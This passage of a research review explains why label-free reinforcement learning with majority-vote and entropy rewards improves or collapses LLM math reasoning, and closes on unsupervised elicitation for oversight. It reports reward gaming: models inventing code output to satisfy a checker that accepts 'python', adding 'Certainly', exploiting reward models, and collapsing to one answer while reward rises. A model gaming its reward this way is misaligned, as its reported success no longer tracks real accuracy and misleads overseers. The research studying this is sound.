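As stated, the theorem requires only that the first majority answer's share of responses rise at every update, which doesn't guarantee that the share approaches 1. Successive rises of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on would take a share of 0.60 only to 0.70. If each update reaches the optimum, the policy in the limit produces only responses that end in that answer, in their original proportions. The share's remaining distance to 1 is then eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each update, which is about 0.37 for $\beta=1$.

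He and colleagues checked this on four MATH-500 problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 rollouts per update. The most common answer to each problem stayed the same throughout, and its share of the responses rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% after 50 updates.

On this account, a wrong vote can't help with the problem it labels, and pass@1 should level off at the accuracy of the initial vote. Zuo and colleagues' models went well past that level, so something must be carrying over from one problem to another.

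### Training on one problem can change another

He et al. looked for this in a second set of experiments, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward instead of a vote. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 epochs each. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more confident in the answer it already gave.

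They then picked six problems on which the highest-reward response was usually wrong and again trained on each separately. This time they tested the model on two problems it hadn't trained on, and its answers to both went from wrong to right, even though the training had entrenched a mistake on the training problem.

This is less surprising than it sounds because the two test problems were the same two that the model had begun to answer correctly when it trained on them directly. They were therefore already problems where becoming more decisive led to the right answer. The experiment shows that sharpening spreads between problems, but with only two test problems, chosen this way, it can't show how often the spread helps.

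In a further experiment that did use majority votes, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the leading answer was wrong but had more than 40% of 64 votes. During training, one or two of the majority votes were right in a few early updates, and after 100 updates none were. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. They attribute the improvement to the small number of problems, which limits how far the policy as a whole can move.

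Better formatting could also explain the improvement. Zhu and Kang (2026) give some evidence for this in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They found that at least 16% of the wrong-answer labels Shao and colleagues had used with Qwen2.5-Math-7B were actually correct, for example because a problem had several valid answers. They removed these and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. On MATH-500, it scored 9 points lower than a model trained with correct labels and no better than one rewarded only for boxing its answer.

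The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over their benchmarks. When every label was wrong, the trained model also solved fewer problems than the untrained one if both had several attempts. So if only wrong labels are available, the useful part of the gain may be little more than presentation. Majority voting usually produces a mixture of right and wrong labels, which is the case the second account addresses.

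### A whole batch: shrinkage and misdirection

GRPO adds up the gradients from all the problems in a batch and then makes a single change to the model's parameters. Let $G_{\text{label}}$ be the total with correct labels and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the total with majority votes. The two rewards are identical wherever the majority is right, so the totals differ only because of the problems where it is wrong. Wilson and colleagues split the vote's total into two parts:

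$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{label}}+E.$$

The first part points in the same direction as the labelled update. The shrinkage, $\lambda$, is the fraction of the labelled step that is missing. The second part, $E$, is at right angles to the labelled update, and its length relative to $G_{\text{label}}$ is the misdirection, $M$. For example, if a model had two parameters, and the labelled update were (10, 0) and the vote's update (8, 3), the shrinkage would be 0.2 and the misdirection 0.3. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes the direction of the update.

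How large $M$ is depends on whether the errors from different problems agree. A hundred errors of length 1 in unrelated directions add up to a length of about 10, because they mostly cancel. A hundred that all point the same way add up to 100. The formula is

$$M^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of problems in the batch and $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong majority. The typical length of one problem's error, counting only the part perpendicular to the labelled update, is $s_e$, and the typical length of one problem's labelled gradient is $s_g$. The average alignment between problems is $\rho_e$ for their errors and $\rho_g$ for their labelled gradients. Misdirection grows as the errors become more numerous, larger and more aligned, and falls as the labelled gradients become more aligned.

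Suppose half of the votes are wrong, errors are as long as labelled gradients, and $\rho_g=0.02$. The misdirection is then:

| Problems in the batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e=0$) | Shared errors ($\rho_e=0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

As the batch grows, the effect of unrelated errors shrinks, even though half of the labels are still wrong. A larger batch doesn't eliminate the effect of shared errors, which levels off at 0.50.

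Random mistakes are the simplest case. If each reward is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value is $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)r$, where $r$ is the correct reward (0 or 1). Subtracting the group's average removes the constant, so the expected update is the one correct labels would give, multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. If 30% of the rewards are flipped, the expected update keeps its direction and 40% of its size, and if half are flipped, it is zero.

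### What the gradients look like

To test this, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response, which let them compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses. They compared updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

Even two labelled updates don't match if they come from different problems, because most of a gradient is specific to its problem. The researchers therefore split the problems into two halves and compared updates across them. Let $X$ be the cosine between a vote update and a labelled one, $Y$ that between two labelled updates, and $Z$ that between two vote updates. The corrected cosine is

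$$c=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base this is $0.834/\sqrt{0.842\times0.831}$, or about 1. The other models gave similar results before any training (sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1):

| Model | Labels against labels | Votes against labels | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
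| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The errors fit the account. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between labelled gradients was 0.022 for problems where the majority answer was right and 0.007 for problems where it was wrong. For the majority vote's errors, the average alignment was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward.

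A wrong vote also has little influence on its own problem. Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, in all three models they measured. The other problems in the batch caused the rest. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority but some correct responses. The researchers estimate that the batch update made correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems.

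One reason to be careful with these results is that the main comparison leaves out problems on which every response was right or every response was wrong, because they contribute nothing to a labelled update. An actual training run includes these problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the exclusion removed 92 of the 256 problems, most of which the model appears never to have solved, so the vote on them is bound to be wrong. Putting the excluded problems back left the corrected cosine at 0.985 but raised the misdirection within the batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

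Second, some of the shared direction may again come from presentation. Only 67% of Qwen3-4B-Base's first responses contained an answer that the program could extract, and both rewards give the rest 0. Rewarding a wrong majority answer would therefore still teach the model to finish and box its answer on every problem. Wilson and colleagues don't separate this effect from improvement in mathematics.

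### Wrong at random or wrong in the same way

The clearest test of the theory keeps the number of errors fixed and changes only their pattern. Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the correct rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a common rule that picked the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. These are the corrected cosines with the labelled update:

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
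|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30% of the rewards were flipped according to response length, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. This rule is an extreme case because it nearly turns the reward into a preference for short responses. The result shows that shared errors can ruin an update, but not that a real model's errors are shared to nearly this degree.

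Errors that agree across problems do little harm if they are small or point mostly along the labelled update. The errors of an off-the-shelf reward model were slightly more aligned across problems than those from the length rule, but its corrected cosine was 0.98.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in complete training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimals, using a checker with deliberate faults. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model learned to write code and invent the code's output. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it before working that was still mostly correct, and accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with a correct checker.

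They also had the checker accept answers close to the correct one. Accepting near misses only above or only below the correct answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though it let through fewer wrong answers. The one-sided version taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Random errors can harm some models more than others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when none were, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. An update can point in the right direction on average and still be too noisy for a particular model to learn from.

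### Labelled training still ends ahead

If votes and labels give the same expected update, one might expect two training runs to end in the same place. They didn't. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order with each reward, and compared the results on MATH-500 after 20 steps:

| Training | Gain in pass@1 | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.7% |
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
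| Labels | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

The vote produced most of the improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in the majority answer. It mostly taught the model to give on the first try the answer it would already have reached by voting, as He and colleagues' account predicts.

Training with the vote reward can correct some of a model's wrong majority answers. On 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, the untrained model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of them, or 20%, although the model hadn't trained on these problems. Drawing new samples from the same model would change about 7%. Of 68 majority answers that were right before training, only three became wrong.

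A larger batch didn't clearly close the gap with labels. After ten steps with 512 problems per batch instead of 256, maj@64 on the hardest problems was 54.5% with votes and 58.2% with labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors that build up over time may partly explain the gap. The vote's errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, far below the 0.40 for the labelled gradients but well above the 0.001 for a random reward. The total error also grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated. This evidence covers only nine steps of one run.

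### Where the two accounts disagree

The conflict is over the assumption that the majority answer never changes. He and colleagues argue that the leading answer's share keeps rising, so no other answer can overtake it. That is reasonable when the model trains on one problem. In a large batch, nearly all of the change on a problem comes from training on the other problems, which can make its majority answer more or less common. The 13 majority answers that went from wrong to right show that accuracy can rise above that of the initial vote, and He and colleagues' own tests on unseen problems also support this.

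Wang and colleagues also count each problem separately. The upper limit they derive for the loss after training on votes includes the share of problems on which the policy's most likely answer is wrong. Neither more rollouts nor more training problems reduce that term. Wilson and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because the actual loss can be lower than the limit. For the same reason, the share of wrong votes is a poor forecast of what training will do.

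Otherwise the accounts mostly describe training at different scales. Wilson and colleagues compare the directions of single updates, while sharpening is the cumulative effect of many updates. Both effects were visible in the same run. While training on the majority vote corrected wrong majorities on new problems, the gap between the vote-based reward and true accuracy on the training problems widened from 0.09 to 0.15, so wrong majorities there were gaining votes. In the run trained with labels, the gap stayed at about 0.09 to 0.10.

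The batch account also fits some of the best-known results poorly. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal outweighs the problem-specific part only in batches of more than about 40 to 70 problems, depending on the model. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and Zuo and colleagues went through them 80 times. Wilson and colleagues expect this kind of repetition to let errors accumulate, but He and colleagues found that training was more stable on small training sets.

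The accounts agree that training can collapse when many problems share the same mistake. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a majority-vote run that ended with the model answering "1" to almost every problem, although that was correct for only about 2.4% of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse in general to errors that pull many problems in the same direction.

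## Why does label-free training collapse, and what delays it?

*Don't Peek at the Answer* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 7,500 MATH training problems with a majority-vote reward, and the model ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, apparently out of a possible 2, with one point for matching the majority and one for a readable answer. Meanwhile, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is the share of problems whose answer is 1.

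The policy can't easily leave this state. If all eight rollouts answer 1, the update changes nothing. If seven answer 1 and the other gives the correct answer, the correct rollout disagrees with the majority and gets an advantage of −2.65.

A model's reasoning can stay correct even after its final answers have become wrong. In one example, a model trained with majority voting had to add the positions of a curve's two vertical asymptotes. It correctly found −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave 1 as the answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* also measured how far each part of the response had drifted from the original model. The drift rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning. This makes sense because the reward depends only on the answer, and changing a few answer tokens is the most direct way to raise it.

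*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) had described the same failure. In its experiments, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and in the extreme case the model gave the same answer to every problem.

### Five rewards and how they fail

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k with five intrinsic rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. They found three patterns of failure:

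| Reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Sequence probability | Responses became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Responses filled up with repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy, averaged over tokens | Responses filled up with repetition |

The last three are extreme forms of these formulas' length biases. A majority vote counts only final answers, so changing a response's length doesn't directly raise the reward.

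The "slow decline" of self-certainty and majority voting is partly due to the short test. Neither reward had collapsed after one pass through the data, about 270 steps. When *Don't Peek at the Answer* trained for ten passes through MATH, self-certainty also ended in confident repetition, and majority voting ended in near-zero accuracy. Co-rewarding, which takes its labels from a rephrased question, failed in the opposite way, as the model's outputs became more random.

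### Tuning mostly changes the date

He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the KL penalty, the number of rollouts and the size of the mini-batches (the pieces each batch is split into for updates). Nearly every run eventually got worse. A longer run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Majority-vote training collapsed sooner with more rollouts per problem. With eight, it lasted the full pass, but with 16 it collapsed within 220 steps, and with 32 within 180. This fits Wang and colleagues' calculation that a larger vote makes a wrong answer the model prefers more likely to win.

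Small mini-batches had the largest effect. When each contained one problem instead of 64, training collapsed within 20 steps. He and colleagues attribute this to stale rewards, because the policy keeps changing while it learns from rollouts sampled earlier. A simpler explanation may be the larger number of updates per step. Splitting a batch of 64 into single problems gives 64 updates per step, so 20 steps contain about 1,280 updates, and by that count the collapse was not early.

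A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. *Don't Peek at the Answer* suggests this is because the penalty adds up over tokens, so changing just the final number incurs a much smaller penalty than rewriting a whole line of reasoning.

### Why a small training set can be safer

The number of training problems affected collapse more than most settings did. He et al. trained the same model with majority voting on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per batch. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The results were the same across three random seeds for each of the three smallest sets.

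This holds even though the small sets involve far more repetition. Each of the 32 problems came up 600 times, compared with about 38 times for each of the 512. He and colleagues suggest that a model trained on only a few problems memorizes the answers without changing its general behaviour. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the 512-problem run drifted about twice as far from the original model as the 32-problem run.

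The experiment ran for only 600 steps, while the best-tuned large run lasted 1,000, so it can't show that training on small sets stays stable indefinitely. There is some reason to expect that it does, because the model soon gave the same answer almost every time it tried any one of the 32 problems, which left little to update.

Training can do harm even when it remains stable. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, training by majority vote on the test questions left Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 6.7% on AIME 2024, about where it started. But its pass@16 fell from 23.3% to 6.7%, so it no longer found some correct answers that it used to reach occasionally. The Qwen model that Wang and colleagues saw collapse on AIME 2025 had trained on only 30 problems.

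### A theory of the shared direction

The sharpening theorem treats one problem at a time, so it can't explain why the number of problems matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (October 2026) offers an explanation based on a model simple enough to solve.

In this model there are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy's preference on problem $i$ is a logit $z_i$, which the logistic function turns into the probability $p$ of answering plus. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 0.5 means 62%. Each logit has two parts:

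$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

The first part, $u_i$, is specific to problem $i$. The second, $v$, is shared by all problems, and the coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly it affects each one. In a language model, $v$ might be a general tendency to answer "1".

With three votes per problem, training pushes a logit towards its current majority answer with average strength

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is zero when the model is undecided, strongest when it is about 79% confident, and weak again when it is nearly certain.

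Suppose half of the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, all equally strongly, so that their pushes on $v$ cancel. If chance then moves $v$ slightly towards plus, the plus problems become a little more confident and the minus problems a little less. Below 79%, more confidence means a stronger push, so the plus problems now outweigh the minus problems and $v$ moves further towards plus. Above 79%, more confidence means a weaker push, so the minus problems outweigh the plus problems and $v$ moves back.

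Whether training collapses therefore depends on whether the shared bias $v$ grows too large before the model becomes confident in its individual answers. Once its confidence has passed 79% on most problems, the danger is over. But with $N$ problems, each gets only $1/N$ of the training, while all of them contribute to $v$. A larger training set delays the rise in confidence on each problem and gives the shared bias more time to grow.

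Let $a$ be the initial size of each logit, and $F^\star\approx0.0962$ the strongest possible push. By the time the problems are out of danger, the shared bias has grown by a factor of $e^\Lambda$, where

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\ln\frac{F^\star}{F(a)}.$$

In simulations, collapse set in when $\Lambda$ reached about 2.6, which corresponds to 13-fold growth. The critical number of problems is then

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln\big(F^\star/F(a)\big)}.$$

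With an initial confidence of $a=0.5$, the probability of the preferred answer is 0.622, so $F(a)=0.622\times0.378\times0.245\approx0.0576$. The logarithm of $0.0962/0.0576$ is about 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, this gives $N_c\approx2.6/(0.01\times0.514)\approx506$ problems, close to the 536 found in the simulations. The bias grows less than threefold with 200 problems and about 170-fold with 1,000.

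The critical number of 506 comes from a toy model and depends on the coupling, which was set to 0.1 for illustration, not measured from a language model. In the simulations, a coupling of 0.035 moved the critical number to 5,750, and a coupling of 0.28 moved it to 60. The agreement between 506 and the boundary that He and colleagues found between 128 and 512 problems is therefore not evidence for the theory. The theory gives a reason for a boundary to exist but can't be used to predict where it is.

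The best evidence for the mechanism comes from a small Transformer trained to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. One version had no shared direction, because its output always changed sign when the two groups swapped places, and it never collapsed. Restoring a shared bias caused collapse, and a stronger bias caused it more often.

The theory was much worse at forecasting collapse. Predictions based on measurements of the untrained network matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. In one setting the formula gave no growth, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. One reason is that real networks have many shared directions. When a bonus for balanced answers stopped the Transformer from giving the same answer every time, another pattern unrelated to the task took over, and accuracy still fell to chance.

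### Which models last longer?

In the toy model, a model that starts out confident is less likely to collapse, and He et al. found a similar pattern in language models. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a model of the same size that had been trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version of it also collapsed, but later.

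The evidence on model size is mixed. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B, and that the 3B version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, lasted longer than the 8B version. But in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, weaker models were more prone to collapse. Training the much larger Qwen3-14B-Base with majority voting raised its accuracy on held-out MATH problems from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8%. After ten passes through the training data, accuracy had fallen to 75.1%, which is below where it started but not a collapse.

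He and colleagues propose using these differences to choose a model for labelled training. They run a short majority-vote test on each candidate to find its Model Collapse Step, the first step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the true ones. Among seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from labelled training. With settings that speed up collapse, testing all seven took 662 steps and less than a fifth of the tokens that labelled training would have needed.

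The sample is only seven models. Three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so a strong correlation could come mostly from the difference between these two clusters.

The measure, as He and colleagues define it, needs labels, because counting correct rewards requires the correct answers, although they write that it needs none. Whether a model falls below the 1% threshold also depends on the problem set. The model that answered "1" to everything was still right 2.4% of the time, so about 2.4% of its rewards were correct and it would never have counted as collapsed.

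### Learning the answer without the reasoning

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, looked for the property that separates models that learn from those that fail. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles with three kinds of weak supervision: very few labels, wrong labels, and no labels.

Without labels, only the mathematics-specialized Qwen models improved, and only with majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B made some progress on science and then collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

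The runs with very few labels suggest a reason. Each model trained on eight labelled problems until its reward stopped rising:

| Model | Steps until the reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 by then (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |

Llama learned the eight answers fastest but improved least on new problems. Its responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain this. But many of its correct answers came with reasoning that, according to a language-model judge, did not support them. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing answers and attaching reasoning that did not lead to them.

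They then tried to fix this before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Only full reasoning made the model's later answers better supported and allowed it to improve under majority voting. The effect was largest when the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. This combination also helped when labels were very few or wrong.

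This is good evidence that preparation matters, but the preparation still needs labels. The label-free stage succeeded because it followed a labelled stage, in which Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that ended in a known correct answer.

### Keeping the reward off the answer tokens

If the model collapses by learning to write a popular answer, one remedy is to stop training it on the answer. OM-GRPO, the method in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, still rewards each rollout for the popularity of its answer, but the update skips the tokens inside the answer box. Training can then increase the reward only by changing the reasoning before the box.

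OM-GRPO also improves the vote by showing the model two of its own solutions at a time and asking for only a final answer. Eight rollouts form 56 ordered pairs, which add 56 answers to the original eight. Collecting these 64 answers takes about a quarter of the time needed to sample 64 full solutions.

These are averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code, general knowledge and following instructions:

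| Model | Before | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

OM-GRPO's lead over majority voting is modest because the table uses the best checkpoint of any method that later collapsed. Its main benefit is that nobody has to find that checkpoint. Over ten passes through the data, OM-GRPO stayed close to training with labels while majority voting collapsed. Without the mask, OM-GRPO collapsed too. On Qwen3-14B-Base, it peaked at 80.6% and finished at 80.3%.

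Partial masking gives the clearest evidence that the answer tokens cause the collapse. When these tokens received a quarter of the normal update, training remained stable. At half, accuracy declined slowly, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly. The mask also helped with an entropy reward on writing tasks, where a model trained without the mask soon learned to answer nearly every request with three dots.

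Of the remedies proposed so far, this one has the strongest claim to prevent collapse and not just delay it. Its ten passes amount to about 74,000 problem attempts (about 580 steps of 128 problems each), whereas the best-tuned majority-vote run of He and colleagues failed after about 64,000. It could fail later, because the reward still favours popular answers and the model could learn reasoning that always leads to the same answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* argues that the KL penalty would outweigh any reward gained this way, and its measurements show no sign of the reasoning becoming uniform, but the penalty gave little protection in other experiments.

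Scoring each step of the reasoning did not prevent collapse. Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within about 40 training steps with each of three reward models. Unlike a program or proof checker that tests the answer itself, these reward models are trained networks, and a policy can learn to exploit their errors.

### Watching for answers that disappear

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* follows individual problems during majority-vote training. Early on, the most common answer to a problem often changes from one step to the next. Then it settles, and if it settles on a wrong answer, the correct one rarely returns. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the votes were still changing and in 3.3% after they had settled.

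The paper's method, TTRL-Guard, uses these changes as a warning that needs no labels:

- While the vote on a problem keeps changing, its updates count for less.
- During the same period, a minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes earns a small reward, which helps to keep it alive.
- If the vote was once contested and one answer now dominates, training often skips the problem.

Compared with ordinary voting, TTRL-Guard raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The paper highlights a 54% relative improvement on AIME 2025, where the score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, or between two and three more problems solved.

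It also reports that the share of problems on which Llama got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, so TTRL-Guard reduces the damage but does not prevent it. The paper counts 53.8% of MATH-500 problems as "degraded" under ordinary voting and describes them as going from correct to incorrect. But if the model got all of these wrong, its accuracy could be at most 46.2%, and the paper reports 52.1%. Unless the two figures come from different runs, the model still solves many of the "degraded" problems, but less often.

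The warning also doesn't show whether the consensus is correct. The vote stops changing whether the model has settled on the right answer or a wrong one, so skipping such problems will sometimes discard useful training.

### Reweighting by the model's internal states

*SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations to decide which rollouts to trust. It averages the activations over each response into one vector, then measures how the vectors in a group differ. The responses may have become too similar if nearly all the variation lies along one direction, or may have little in common if it is spread evenly over many.

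SpeCal counts the directions using the effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k)$, where $p_k$ is direction $k$'s share of the variation. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while a 90/10 split gives about 1.4. SpeCal gives more weight to a group if its responses vary a lot and its effective rank is moderate. Within the group, it gives more weight to a rollout that differs from the average in ways that the other rollouts also do. It leaves the rewards unchanged and adjusts only how much influence each rollout has.

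On two 8B models, SpeCal beat the best earlier label-free methods by an average of 2.7 points on mathematics and 1.1 points on general reasoning. These accuracy gains don't show whether the method prevents collapse. It may miss some cases, because its vectors average over every token in a response and a few answer tokens barely affect them. For example, a group of rollouts with varied, sensible reasoning could look healthy even if they all ended in "1".

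### Buying a few labels

A small number of labels could help more than any of these adjustments, and their simplest use is to decide when to stop training. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best majority-voting checkpoint achieved 83% of the improvement from labelled training, even though the run later collapsed. *Don't Peek at the Answer* used 5,000 labelled validation problems to find that checkpoint, but far fewer would be enough to detect a total collapse. On 50 problems, a fall from 44% to 2.4% would mean going from 22 correct answers to about one. A slow decline would be harder to detect. The 14B model's drop from 79.8% to 75.1% would be a difference of about two problems out of 50, which could easily be due to chance.

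The most extreme kind of collapse can be detected without any labels, simply by counting the distinct answers in a batch. A batch of 128 different problems should have many different answers, but in the majority-vote run the number of distinct answers fell towards one. This check would miss a model that gives varied wrong answers.

Labels can also supply the reward. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned about as much from eight labelled problems as from 2,048 over the same number of steps. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the labels wrong as with clean labels, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong.

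The experiment needed more than eight labels, because Rahman and colleagues had to have answers to the whole pool to remove every problem that a model solved in all or none of 16 attempts. Some of Qwen's gain probably didn't depend on the labels, given how much it improves with random rewards. Llama is the more useful case, and it needed at least 512 labelled problems to improve meaningfully on new ones.

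## What happens to safety and human oversight when a model supplies its own reward?

A few labels can show that training is going wrong, but only if someone can write them. Some researchers therefore see label-free training as a possible way to oversee work that people can't judge reliably, as well as a way to save money.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that human supervision becomes unreliable on hard tasks because a model can copy people's mistakes or learn to exploit flaws in their feedback. But a pretrained model has already picked up concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness from text, so training may only need to draw them out, an approach called unsupervised elicitation.

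### Searching for labels that fit together

Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels claims as true or false without any correct answers. A claim might be that a solution is right, or that one response is more helpful than another. ICM looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims}\big)-I(D).$$

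The sum is high when the model can confidently predict each label after seeing the others as examples. $I(D)$ counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Giving every claim the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, and the contradiction count is meant to prevent this. For comparisons between responses, the rule is that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. Without that rule, the search almost always ended with identical labels. For mathematics, the rule is that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true, but a search could still satisfy it by labelling every solution false.

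ICM starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and gradually declines. It therefore keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 points with 61% probability at the first step and about 2% at step 1,000. Accepting some lower scores lets the search recover from early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark dropped only moderately.

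The search uses no reinforcement learning. Its labels can be used to fine-tune a model or to train a reward model that then supplies the reward.

### How the labels compare with human ones

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on labels from different sources:

| Task | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
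| Recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On a fourth task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, ICM reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for human labels. Each human training label came from one annotator, while the test answers were the majority view of four people. ICM therefore predicted a human consensus better than individual people's labels did. That is useful, but it provides little evidence about how ICM would perform on questions where the consensus is wrong.

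The blog task comes closest to supervision beyond human ability, because five human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Researchers could score answers to it only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

The accuracy of ICM's labels doesn't fully explain these results. Correct labels with random errors added at the same overall rate gave clearly worse performance. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. That would help performance, but mistakes that fit the model's understanding should also be easy to learn.

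They then trained a general assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and ran reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes. For comparison, they trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels. The two scored about the same on average, with the label-free assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, presumably also trained on human preferences, so the test measured how well both assistants met an existing human standard.

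With 5,000 pairs, ICM's reward model slightly beat the human-labelled one for Claude 3.5 Haiku but lost to it for Claude 4 Sonnet, the stronger model. This is some evidence against the argument that human labels matter less as models improve. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are broadly better than people at the tasks.

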